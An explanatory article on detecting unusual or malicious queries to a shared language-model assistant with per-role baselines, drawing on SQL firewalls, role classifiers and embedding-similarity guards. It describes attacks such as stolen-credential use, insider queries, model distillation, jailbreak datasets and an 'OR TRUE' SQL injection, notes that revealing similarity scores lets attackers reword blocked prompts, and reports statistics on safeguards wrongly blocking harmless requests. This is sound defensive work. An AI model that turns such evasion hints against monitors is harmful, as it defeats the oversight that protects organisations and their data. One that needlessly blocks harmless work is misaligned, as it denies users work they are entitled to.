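# Detecting anomalous or malicious queries to a language model with a record of allowable queries for each access level

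## What is a record of allowable queries for each access level?

A record of allowable queries is a security measure for organisations that give many people the same language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude). For each access level, the organisation stores the questions people at that level normally ask, or patterns software has learned from them. Software compares new questions with the record for the asker's level and flags any that differ too much. The organisation revises the record as people's work changes. Engineers first built such records for databases, in tools called "SQL firewalls" (SQL is the standard language for database queries). Researchers have since tested parts of the idea on language models, but no published test seems to cover all of it.

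Suppose a hospital's clinicians, accountants and human-resources managers all use one assistant. Clinicians mostly ask it about patients, accountants about invoices, and human-resources managers about contracts and leave. *CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its firewall for language models with a similar example, in which a doctor asks for the hospital's 2024 revenue, "including detailed income". The doctor gets the figures without the firewall and a refusal with it.

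The figures leak because the software that finds documents for the assistant doesn't check who is asking. Most company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The software turns the question and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. It then fetches the documents closest to the question. For a question about income, those are the accounts, so unless the hospital adds a check, the model receives the accounts and uses them to answer the clinician.

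### Entitlements, baselines and lists

An entitlement is what a user is authorised to see or do. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines authorisation in its glossary as a right or permission to access a system resource. Organisations usually attach permissions to roles such as "clinician" or "accountant" rather than to individuals, and each person gets the permissions of their role. This practice is called role-based access control. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) connects it with the principle of least privilege, under which people should have access only to what their role requires.

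Entitlements can be exact in a database. Klisura and colleagues gave each role a list of permitted tables and columns, and a query complied only if every table and column it used was on the list. A role that could read the table of students but not its email column could not get an answer about students' emails. A question in ordinary English names no tables or columns, and a language model has no built-in way to identify who is asking, which helps explain why models often fail to follow access rules.

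A baseline is the set of stored queries, or the patterns learned from them, that count as normal for one entitlement. It reflects what people actually ask, which can differ a good deal from what the entitlement allows them to ask. For example, clinicians may be allowed to read the hospital's fire-safety manual but never ask about it.

*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate suspicious activity, sets baselines for a whole simulated organisation. The organisation is a healthcare company with 13 departments and 60 job titles, and each title has its own baseline. A compliance analyst, for example, averages 3 login events a day, with a standard deviation of 1, and uses a remote connection about 15% of the time. Each simulated employee also varies a little from the average for the job. These baselines describe actions such as logging in and opening files, whereas a baseline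 for an assistant would describe questions, which are harder to count.

An allowlist admits only what is listed and treats everything else as suspect. NIST's entry for *application allowlisting* describes the software version as a list of programs authorised to run "according to a well-defined baseline". A denylist stops only what is listed and lets everything else through. NIST's entry for *blacklist*, the older name for a denylist, describes a list of things already associated with malicious activity. A denylist therefore lets through any attack that nobody has seen before, while an allowlist stops that attack but also stops every new harmless request.

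An allowlist of programs can require an exact match because a program is the same file each time it runs. People rarely word a question the same way twice, so an allowlist of questions has to admit any question similar enough to one on the list, and somebody has to decide how similar it must be.

### The path of a query

The system first identifies the user, normally from the login, and looks up the entitlement for the user's role. USPTO's *US 12,393,719 B2* (2025), a United States patent, describes this step for a private database. A proxy, meaning a program that sits between the users and the data, identifies the user and the request. It then checks the user's permissions and activity history, including any sudden change in the scope or frequency of queries, before accessing the database. In the hospital too, checking before retrieval keeps the accounts from reaching the model, so its answers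 cannot reveal them.

Next comes the anomaly score, a number that says how far a query lies from a baseline. A simple version is the distance between the embedding of the new question and the nearest embedding in the baseline. *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) applies a similar idea to database queries, flagging those whose embeddings lie far from learned normal behaviour. The hospital could also score the hour of the request or the number of records it would return. Kumar and Spafford (1994), in *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, give a formula for combining several measures into one score:

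a₁S₁² + a₂S₂² + … + aₙSₙ²

Each S is the abnormality of one measure, and each a is a positive weight that sets how much the measure counts. Suppose that all the weights are 1. The clinician asks for the income at noon, so the subject scores 3 and everything else scores 0, for a total of 9. Another clinician asks about slightly more patients than usual, slightly late in the evening, on a slightly unfamiliar subject. That makes three scores of 1 and a total of 3. Because of the squaring, one large departure outweighs several small ones. (The formula treats the measures as independent. Where they are not, as Kumar and Spafford point out, the combination has to be more complicated.)

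The threshold is the anomaly score above which the system flags a query. At a threshold of 5, the system flags the income question but not the evening question, which is answered immediately. The hospital can respond to a flagged query by questioning the clinician (for instance, asking for a reason), holding the query until a colleague has reviewed it, or blocking it. Blocking protects the data best, but it is a poor choice when a doctor urgently needs unusual information about a patient. The income question is not very urgent, so holding it does little harm.

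Finally, the system logs the user, the role, the query, the score and the outcome. The log can be used to revise the baseline and to find patterns that no single query would reveal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for repeated near-duplicates of a refused request and for rapid shifts in a session's topic, such as a move from harmless questions to sensitive data. If the clinician follows the refused income question with one about the finance director's annual summary and another about earnings per ward, the log shows all three questions in order.

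### Unusual queries and malicious queries

A baseline records past activity but not what the organisation forbids, so a high score shows only that a query is unusual. Whether it is also an attack depends on those rules, because all intrusions are defined relative to a security policy, as *Intrusion Classification* by the security group COAST at Purdue University puts it.

Anomaly detection nevertheless rests on the premise that attacks are a subset of unusual activity. Kumar and Spafford thought this reasonable for an outsider who breaks into an account knowing nothing of its owner's habits. They also warned that it often fails, partly because an intruder can build an attack out of steps that are each perfectly normal. Activity can be intrusive or not, and anomalous or not, and they gave all four combinations a probability above zero. At the hospital the combinations look like this:

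| | Usual for clinicians | Unusual for clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | A clinician asks which drugs a patient is allergic to. The assistant answers. | A clinician who has just taken charge of a department's budget asks about its income. A flag here is a false positive. |
| **Malicious** | A clinician asks for a patient's test results in order to pass them to a newspaper. With no flag, this is a missed attack. | A stranger with a clinician's password asks for the hospital's detailed income. The flag is correct. |

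The two cells on the right can contain the same words. A detector that sees only the question gives both the same score, so somebody has to find out which cell the query belongs in. *LEGION* deliberately creates a similar difficulty by including compliance analysts, whose job involves opening many files in a short time, which can look just like stealing them.

Whether a query is permitted is separate from whether it is unusual or malicious. If the new budget-holder already has the right to see the department's income, her question is authorised but still unusual. If nobody has updated her role yet, the question is unauthorised, even though she means no harm.

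### Four threats

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) classified attackers by whether they were authorized to use the computer and whether they were authorized to use the data. Three of the four threats to the hospital assistant fit that scheme fairly well.

The study calls an outsider with stolen credentials a masquerader. Because the masquerader has the right name and password, the computer treats them as a legitimate user. The intrusion adds to the real owner's activity, so it might show up as activity at odd hours or as an abnormal volume or pattern of requests. Detection works best with a record of each person's own habits. A baseline for clinicians in general is coarser, and a thief who steals a clinician's password and asks clinical questions may fit it well. Yao and colleagues assume a roughly similar attacker, who imitates a legitimate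 user while sending carefully built queries.

An insider who asks questions outside their role has a valid login but no right to the data. The income question in the example is such a case if the clinician has no business with the accounts. Role baselines suit this case better than any other because accountants and clinicians ask about different subjects, and a single question is enough to show the difference.

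An insider who misuses data within their role, like the clinician with the newspaper contact, is much harder to catch. James P. Anderson Co. expected such people to leave no abnormal pattern in the logs, and thought statistical methods were unlikely to detect someone who took two extra records, though someone who took thousands would stand out. Permissions don't help against small thefts either. Kumar and Spafford observed that access control determines whether a user may open something but doesn't limit what the user then does with it.

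The fourth threat, harvesting the model's capabilities, has no counterpart in 1980. The attacker sends many queries, each of which may be harmless on its own, and trains another model on the answers, which is called distillation. This mainly threatens the company that built the model rather than the hospital, but the attacker could use a hospital account as well as any other. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says that illicit distillation of its Claude models takes place at industrial scale and can reproduce their capabilities without their safeguards. Security researchers call this kind of harvesting "extraction", a term they also use for obtaining protected data or a system's hidden instructions through queries.

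The 1980 study also described the "clandestine user", an attacker who controls the machine itself. A record of queries does not help against this attacker, who can keep activity out of the logs.

### Access tiers at model providers

Companies that build language models also use entitlements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. A request for help with penetration testing, where a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can therefore be forbidden on Fable but acceptable on Mythos. Similarly, the income question is routine for an accountant but forbidden to a clinician.

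Fable's safeguards also have an outcome that isn't on the hospital's list. Help Net Security reported that when they block a request, Anthropic has an older and less capable model answer it, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

False positives have been a problem for this arrangement from the start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published with the first version in June, acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the eliminated blocks were probably false positives.

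These safeguards are closer to a denylist than to a baseline. They target high-risk kinds of request, so a very unusual but harmless question would presumably pass. The protections against distillation come nearer to a record of normal use, because they depend on how someone uses the model over time. Anthropic monitors usage across multiple requests for patterns of misuse, and it keeps data for safety monitoring for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Jacobs reported in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that the first Fable already sent suspected distillers to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has said that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

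## How do databases learn and enforce normal SQL queries?

An SQL firewall learns normal queries by recording them while people and programs work as usual. Because software can reduce an SQL query to an exact pattern, commercial firewalls log or block any query whose pattern isn't in the recording. Research systems instead estimate which role or user a query most likely came from.

### Reducing a query to a pattern

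An SQL database keeps its data in tables. A table of patients has a row for each patient and a column for each kind of information, such as name or ward. A query names the columns to return, the table that holds them and a condition that picks out the rows. Two clinicians looking up two patients might send these queries:

```
SELECT name, ward FROM patients WHERE patient_id = 17
select name, ward from patients where patient_id = 4052
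```

MySQL, a widely used database system, converts every query to a normalised form before its firewall examines it. MySQL's *performance schema statement digests* gives the rule: the conversion keeps the structure of the query and the names of databases and tables, and it replaces literal values, such as names and dates, with a marker. Both queries become this pattern:

```
SELECT name , ward FROM patients WHERE patient_id = ?
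```

A third query does not:

```
SELECT name, ward FROM patients WHERE patient_id = 17 OR TRUE
```

The last two words make the condition true for every row, so the query returns every patient in the hospital. They also add to the query's structure, which changes its pattern. Attackers can insert such words by typing them into a badly written web form, an attack called SQL injection.

The conversion happens in the parser, the part of the database that works out a query's grammatical structure. According to Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5*, the server then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the normalised text. Checking whether two queries have the same pattern therefore requires no judgement about what they mean. MariaDB's *Performance Schema Digests*, from a closely related database, gives the example of two queries that both ask for customers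 under 20 but use different tables. They get different fingerprints. (The match is not always exact. MariaDB cuts the normalised text off at 1,024 bytes, so two long queries that differ only after that point can end up with the same fingerprint.)

Normalisation also discards information. A clinician who looks up a famous patient out of curiosity produces the same pattern as one who looks up a patient on the ward, because the queries differ only in the number that the marker replaced.

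### MySQL Enterprise Firewall

An administrator first creates a profile, which consists of an allowlist and the accounts it applies to. The firewall accepts every query until a profile exists. The administrator then puts the profile in recording mode, connects with one of its accounts, and runs the queries that should count as normal. The firewall accepts them all and adds their patterns to the allowlist.

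In MySQL's example of a film-rental database, one account runs three queries, but the allowlist records four patterns because the program that makes the connection automatically sends a query of its own. MySQL therefore advises administrators to train the firewall with the same software that people will use later. Otherwise, the firewall might block queries that an unfamiliar program sends automatically.

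After training, the administrator chooses between two modes. In detecting mode, the firewall runs queries that match nothing on the list but logs them as suspicious. In protecting mode, it refuses them and returns an error. In the film example, a request for film 98 passes even though the training included only film 1. The firewall blocks the same request with "OR TRUE" added, a request to list certain tables, and a command to empty a log. The account had every privilege on the film database, so permissions alone would have let the "OR TRUE" query through.

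Profiles can cover a single account or a group, and a group profile is close to a baseline for one access level. One member can train the list for the whole group, which gives the administrator more control over what goes on it. MySQL recommends group profiles for all new uses. In MySQL 9.7, the component that replaces the older version of the firewall doesn't support single-account profiles.

If a person belongs to several groups, the firewall accepts a query that matches the list of any group in protecting mode, and it accepts every query if any of the groups is in recording or detecting mode. For example, a clinician who also belongs to a research group whose profile is still in recording mode can run any query that the database's ordinary permissions allow, however strict the clinicians' profile is.

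### Oracle SQL Firewall

Oracle's firewall makes a list for each database user. It also records what Oracle calls the context of the connection, which consists of the network address of the user's computer, the name of the program making the connection, and the user's operating system username.

The administrator starts a capture for one user, who works normally from trusted machines. The firewall stores only queries that run successfully and replaces their literal values. The administrator checks that the captured queries cover enough of the user's work, stops the capture, and has the firewall generate an allowlist of queries and contexts. If the user sometimes works from an address that the capture missed, the administrator can add that address by hand.

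The administrator can then enforce the list of queries, the list of contexts, or both. According to Oracle's instructions, the firewall enforces both by default but logs mismatches without blocking them. With blocking on, an unlisted query produces an error but leaves the user connected, while an unlisted context ends the connection. Oracle's sample log includes a query for salaries above a certain amount that was blocked for a context violation, so the firewall blocked it because of the connection, not because it asked for salaries.

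Checking context helps against a thief with a stolen password, who may send only normal queries but from an address that isn't on the list. The firewall checks context only when the session begins, so it would not notice a thief who sat down at a clinician's unlocked computer.

When a software update changes the queries an application sends, the administrator can delete the capture and start again, or add queries from the violation log to the list.

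Both firewalls identify users by their database accounts. If a hospital's assistant sends everyone's queries through one account, the firewall learns what is normal for the assistant as a whole, and accountants' and clinicians' queries end up on the same list. The assistant would have to use a different account for each role to keep the roles' queries on separate lists.

Exact lists suit applications, which send the same query patterns repeatedly, better than they suit people. Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)*, argue that nobody can specify every legitimate query in advance, partly because SQL allows many ways of asking for the same information. They cite a major US bank whose databases received about 17 million queries in 19 hours. Recording queries during a training period saves the administrator from writing the list, but the list still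 omits any legitimate query that nobody sent during that period.

### From user profiles to role profiles

Research systems replace the exact list with a statistical profile. An early one, DEMIDS (2000), built profiles of individual users from database logs. It assumed that each user has a "working scope", meaning a set of columns that the user tends to query together, often with typical values. To find such sets, DEMIDS gave each set of columns a distance:

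distance = w × (distance in the database's structure) + (1 − w) × (1 − frequency of joint use)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1, and a security officer chooses the weight w. For example, a bank teller might often look up customers' savings accounts. The columns for this task are close together in the database, with a structural distance of 0.33, and the teller uses them together as often as any set, so their frequency is 1. With w at 0.5, their overall distance is 0.17. Two columns that are further apart (0.67) and that the teller never uses together have an overall distance of 0.83, so DEMIDS would leave them out of the teller's working scope.

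If the teller normally enters transactions, a query for credit-card numbers stands out because it uses new columns. DEMIDS could also notice a teller who kept entering transactions but sent much of the money to one account. The columns would be the same, but the account number would keep recurring. MySQL's and Oracle's firewalls would miss this second theft, since normalisation removes the account number.

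In *Intrusion Detection in RBAC-administered Databases* (2005), Bertino, Kamra and colleagues regarded DEMIDS as the closest work to their own. They thought profiles of individuals were impractical for databases with many users, so they built one for each role in a role-based access control (RBAC) system. In their example, a hospital clerk normally looks up addresses to send bills. If the clerk suddenly retrieves every column of the relevant tables and all the patients' addresses at once, the system should at least raise an alarm.

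Another reason to group people is statistical. Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, expected a very active user's profile to fit that person's habits too tightly and cause false positives. They expected the profile of someone who rarely uses the database to be too vague and miss attacks.

The 2005 system summarised each query by its command, its tables and its columns. The 2007 version also recorded the tables and columns in the query's condition. Both papers tried three levels of detail. Suppose an accountant asks for the names and addresses of patients along with the amounts of their bills:

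| Level of detail | What the profile records about the columns returned |
|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 tables, 3 columns |
| Medium | 2 columns from "patients", 1 from "bills" |
| Fine | "name" and "address" from "patients", "amount" from "bills" |

The coarse summary can be enough to distinguish a few very different roles, but it fails when two roles use similar numbers of columns from different tables.

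### Predicting the role behind a query

Bertino and colleagues turned detection into a guessing game. A program called a naive Bayes classifier sees the summary of a query without the user's role and predicts which role it came from. If the prediction differs from the user's actual role, the system raises an alarm. The classifier picks the role r for which this product is largest:

P(r) × P(a₁ | r) × P(a₂ | r) × … × P(aₙ | r)

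P(r) is the share of past queries that came from the role. Each a is a feature of the new query, such as the use of a particular table, and P(a | r) is how often that feature appears in the role's past queries. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent once the role is known. This assumption is false for a table and its columns, but the method still predicts the correct role as long as that role gets the largest product.

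A feature that a role has never used would have a probability of zero, which would make the whole product zero whatever the other features were. The classifier avoids this by mixing in the feature's frequency across all roles:

P(a | r) = (nᵣ + m × n/N) / (Nᵣ + m)

Here nᵣ is the number of the role's queries that have the feature and Nᵣ is its total number of queries, while n and N are the same counts across all roles. The constant m, which Kamra and colleagues set to 100, determines how much weight the general frequency gets.

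Suppose the hospital has stored 1,000 queries, 800 from clinicians and 200 from accountants. The table "invoices" appears in 120 of the accountants' queries and its column "amount" in 100. Clinicians have used neither. For clinicians, the formula gives the table a probability of 12/900, or about 0.013, and the column about 0.011. For accountants the figures are 0.44 and 0.37. If these are the only two features, the products are:

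- clinicians: 0.8 × 0.013 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0001
- accountants: 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.37 ≈ 0.03

The classifier predicts "accountant" by a wide margin. If the query came from a clinician's account, the system raises an alarm.

The check is fast, taking 1.54 milliseconds per query in the slowest case Bertino and colleagues reported. It also works for people with several roles, because it compares the predicted role with the one attached to each query. But the classifier always picks a role, even for a query that would be unusual for every role, so an unusual query raises no alarm if the classifier happens to pick the sender's own role.

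### The original error rates

Both papers tested the method on real queries that eight applications sent to a company-style database. The 2007 test used 8,368 queries to a database with 130 tables and 1,201 columns. The data did not include roles, so the researchers treated each application as a role. They simulated attacks by changing the role attached to normal queries.

| Level of detail | Missed attacks, Bertino and colleagues | False positives, Bertino and colleagues | Missed attacks, Kamra and colleagues | False positives, Kamra and colleagues |
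|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2% | 18% | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium | 2% | 15% | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Fine | 3.4% | 16% | 2.4% | 17.9% |

(The 2005 paper also reports a recall of 82% to 85%. Recall normally means the share of attacks caught, which would contradict the first column. The numbers agree if the researchers counted legitimate queries as the positives, so that 82% is the share of legitimate queries that passed.)

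Kamra and colleagues called the high false positive rate a matter of concern. At a rate of 17.1%, a bank with 17 million legitimate queries in 19 hours would get about 2.9 million false alarms.

The missed-attack rates are less impressive than they look. The classifier misses a relabelled query only if it mistakes the query for one from the application whose label it now carries, which is just one of seven wrong applications. If the classifier gets 17.1% of queries wrong and its mistakes are spread evenly, it should miss about a seventh of 17.1%, or 2.4%, which is what Kamra and colleagues found. Both error rates therefore largely measure how well the classifier tells eight applications apart. People in eight jobs might be harder to tell apart, since they don't send queries from a fixed program. The test also included no queries from anyone trying to steal data.

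Kamra and colleagues also considered databases without roles. They grouped similar queries, assigned each user to the group that held most of that user's queries, and flagged new queries unusually far from the group's centre. This outlier test missed most of the relabelled queries because each was ordinary for some user. It did better when the researchers generated the attacks at random and the normal queries followed strong patterns. These results suggest using an outlier test for queries that would be unusual for any user and a role classifier for those that are normal for somebody else.

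### The Huawei study

*Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Huawei, uses both an outlier detector and a classifier. The outlier detector is meant to catch outsiders with stolen passwords, who don't know what employees normally ask, while the classifier is meant to catch insiders, who can imitate their colleagues.

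Both rely on language models. The researchers first replaced literal values with question marks, converted everything to lower case and removed each user's duplicate queries. For the outlier detector, they then further trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on SQL by hiding parts of queries and having it predict them. The trained model turns each query into an embedding of 768 numbers.

Three programs score how foreign an embedding is:

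- **Principal component analysis** finds the main ways in which normal embeddings vary and rebuilds each new embedding from those alone. A strange query comes out badly distorted, and the amount of distortion is its score.
- **An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses each embedding and rebuilds it. It also scores the distortion.
- **A one-class support vector machine** learns a boundary around the normal embeddings and scores a query by its position relative to the boundary.

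The system puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It flags a query if the average is above the upper limit for normal queries in the learning period. The test attacks included reading sensitive columns, deleting a table and SQL injection. The study's graphs show that the attacks scored clearly higher than normal queries, but it gives no rate of false positives or missed attacks. The attacks were also rather blatant, and a thief who read one unfamiliar but harmless-looking table would be a harder test.

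The classifier estimates the probability that a query came from each user or role. It flags the query if the most probable user isn't the one who sent it, which is the test Bertino and colleagues used. It also flags the query if the sender is the most probable user but the probability is below that user's threshold.

The researchers chose each threshold using normal queries reserved for this purpose. For each user, they took the queries for which the classifier rated that user the most probable sender, and used the lowest probability among them as the threshold. In an example with 11 users, user 2's threshold is about 0.868 and user 5's is about 0.893. The system also allows a margin of error around each threshold. If user 2 sends a query that the classifier attributes to user 2 with a probability of 0.8, the system flags it. Because the lowest probability sets the threshold, a single unusual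 query could make the detector much more lenient towards a user.

The researchers generated both datasets themselves. One imitates a database shared by human-resources staff, finance staff and database administrators. Each group has about 100 distinct queries, which average 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the groups use some of the same tables. The other dataset comes from customer-management software that the researchers installed on their own machines. It also has three groups, with about 500 distinct queries per user, averaging 200 tokens.

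The study reports the classifier's performance as F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive results that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The researchers compared six models at several sizes of training data:

| Model | Long, 60K | Long, 240K | Long, 390K | Long, 540K | Long, 660K | Short, 7K | Short, 12K | Short, 17K |
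|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| SetFit | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

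The study doesn't define the unit of its training sizes, but they are unlikely to be counts of distinct queries, since each user had only a few hundred.

More data improved every model, most of them greatly. On long queries, DistilBERT's precision rose from 0.34 to 0.96 and its recall from 0.43 to 0.94. SetFit, a method designed for learning from few examples, was the best on long queries with every amount of data, but it scored only 0.61 with the least. A new role with few past queries would therefore get a poor detector at first. LLaMA, the largest kind of model compared, did worse than the much smaller DistilBERT with every amount of data.

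These scores seem to show mainly how well the classifier assigns queries to the right user. The study doesn't describe a separate set of insider attacks, such as queries by someone deliberately imitating a colleague. The earlier tests have the same weakness, but this study's data is less realistic in one respect, because Kamra and colleagues had queries from applications in real use.

The Huawei researchers also assume that the learning period contains no attacks. DEMIDS and the role profiles depend on the same assumption, and a firewall in recording mode accepts every query it receives. If an insider is already stealing data during the learning period, the system learns to treat the theft as normal. In the Huawei design, the thief's queries could also lower the threshold for that user. A common precaution is to remove outliers from the training data. Kamra and colleagues mention this precaution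 but didn't use it, and they note that it can't guarantee clean data.

### What ordinary language lacks

SQL has a strict grammar, so a parser can divide every valid query into a command, columns, tables and conditions, and the database rejects any query it can't parse. Bertino and colleagues build their role profiles entirely from these parts. An assistant, however, will usually answer a clinician's question even if it is a fragment or contains spelling mistakes. The question's grammatical parts also don't correspond to parts of a database. For example, "How did we do last year?" can be a question about income, even though it contains no word for money.

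A second advantage of SQL is that its queries have exact normal forms, because software can tell which parts of a query are values and replace them without changing the kind of data requested. In English, the part that looks like a value may decide what the question is about. If software replaces the owner with a marker, "Show me Mrs Larsen's results" and "Show me the hospital's results" both become "Show me ?'s results". The first asks for a patient's record and the second probably asks for the accounts. In SQL, the two requests would name different tables.

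A firewall can use those table names to identify which data a query will use before the query runs. An assistant with retrieval-augmented generation uses the documents closest to the question, and nobody can tell from the wording which ones those are. Embeddings and classifiers don't need table names or exact matches, so engineers can also use them on English questions. How well they work depends on how much the questions from different roles differ in meaning.

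## How can normal questions in ordinary language be recorded for each role?

An organisation can build the record from its assistant's log. Software removes personal details and known attacks from the logged questions, groups the remaining questions by purpose, turns them into embeddings and stores each one with the asker's role. It then scores every new question against the record. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but mainly in systems that treat all users alike, so their results provide little evidence about differences between roles.

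### Turning a log into a baseline

The hospital first collects a few weeks of questions, along with the role of the person who asked each one. Many questions name patients, so storing them unchanged would create a second copy of confidential information. Software therefore replaces names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses numbered placeholders that show the type of detail. "Show me Mrs Larsen's results" becomes "Show me PERSON_1's results", which is still clearly about a person, as it would not be if a plain question mark replaced the name.

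Their software finds personal details in three ways. It looks for patterns, such as the format of a phone number. It searches for the name of the person the text is known to be about, which in the hospital might be the patient whose file is open. It also runs a program that recognises other people's names. On 100 artificial résumés, the first two methods caught 800 of 900 personal details and missed only the 100 names of referees. With name recognition added, the software caught all 900, and the fastest version took about 13 milliseconds per résumé.

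Résumés that share one layout are an easy test. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 varied texts in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, which had a perfect score in the résumé test, found only 7% of the most sensitive details, a category that includes medical information. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. A rare diagnosis might identify a patient even after the name is removed, but the hospital can't delete every medical detail, because words like "fracture" show that a question is clinical.

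*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides 445,752 jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and 1,094,122 harmless prompts. The hospital could filter out logged questions that closely resemble one of these jailbreaks, and use the harmless prompts to check that the filter doesn't remove too much. The filter would miss a clinician's plainly worded request for the hospital's income because the request contains no trick, so someone who knows what clinicians are allowed to see has to look for such requests.

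Grouping the questions by intent, meaning what the person wants done, makes that review manageable. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name for grouping conversations on Claude.ai. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, and software turns the summaries into embeddings. The k-means algorithm then assigns each summary to the nearest group centre and recalculates the centres, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model gives the remaining groups titles and descriptions, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations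 cost about $49.

A manager could read the titles of the clinicians' groups and strike out any that don't belong, without reading thousands of questions. But the rule about small groups would cause trouble for rare jobs. If only one person coordinates transplants, the rule would discard that person's questions, and the detector would flag similar questions later. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes Clio's privacy protections as heuristic because they don't provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output.

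After the review, the hospital stores each remaining question in a form like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | "What was PERSON_1's potassium level this morning?" |
| Intent | Looking up a test result |
| Embedding | 384 numbers |
| Role | Clinician |
| Context | Ward computer, 10 a.m., patient's file open |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |

The context lets the detector check the circumstances of a question as well as its wording. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, uses similar signals, such as a new device or dataset, or an hour when the person almost never works. The date lets the hospital drop old questions when the work changes.

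### Similarity to the nearest stored question

The simplest score uses the angle between two embeddings. Questions with similar meanings point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1:

cos(q, b) = (q · b) / (‖q‖ × ‖b‖)

Here q is the embedding of the new question and b is that of a stored one. To get q · b, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the embeddings, ‖q‖ and ‖b‖. It does this for every question in the role's baseline Bᵣ and keeps the highest value:

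s(q, r) = the largest cos(q, b) for any b in Bᵣ

The anomaly score is 1 − s, so a minimum similarity of 0.85 is the same as a threshold of 0.15.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the clinicians' baseline consists of three arrows of length 1, pointing at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and the minimum similarity is 0.85. A new question at 25 degrees is 5 degrees from the nearest arrow. The cosine of 5 degrees is 0.996, so the question passes. A question at 60 degrees is 40 degrees from the nearest arrow, which gives a similarity of 0.766, so the system flags it. A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to about 31.8 degrees, so the highest angle that passes is about 51.8 degrees.

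Because the score depends on a single stored question, one mistake in the record can change the result. If an odd question at 90 degrees had been added to the baseline by mistake, the question at 60 degrees would be only 30 degrees from it. The similarity would be 0.866, and the question would pass.

The software company WSO2 includes a version of this test in the gateway it sells, a program that passes requests from applications to language models. According to WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, an administrator writes a list of allowed phrases, a list of denied phrases, or both. The gateway blocks a prompt that is too similar to a denied phrase or not similar enough to any allowed phrase. In one example, an assistant accepts only programming questions. The allowed phrases are "write code", "debug this function", "explain this algorithm" and "help with programming", and the minimum similarity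 is 0.60.

The default minimum is 0.65, so the question at 60 degrees would pass. The company's longer guide, WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, advises administrators to start there, but recommends 0.85 to 0.94 for most uses and warns that 0.60 to 0.74 may admit loosely related prompts. The right value depends partly on the embedding model. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that the E5 family of models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to sentences that people had rated as very different. With those models, a minimum of 0.65 would probably stop very few questions.

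WSO2's allowed phrases are a manually written allowlist, not a baseline built from what people actually ask. The guide mentions separate lists for customers or applications but not for user roles, so the hospital might have to give each role its own application. An optional setting adds the similarity score to the error message, which helps administrators adjust the minimum score but would also help an attacker reword a blocked prompt until it passed.

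### Distance from a role's questions as a whole

Similarity to the nearest question ignores how much a role's questions normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(q, r) = √((q − μᵣ)ᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ (q − μᵣ))

μᵣ is the average embedding of the role's questions. Σᵣ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. A departure counts for less in a direction where the role's questions vary widely than in one where they hardly vary.

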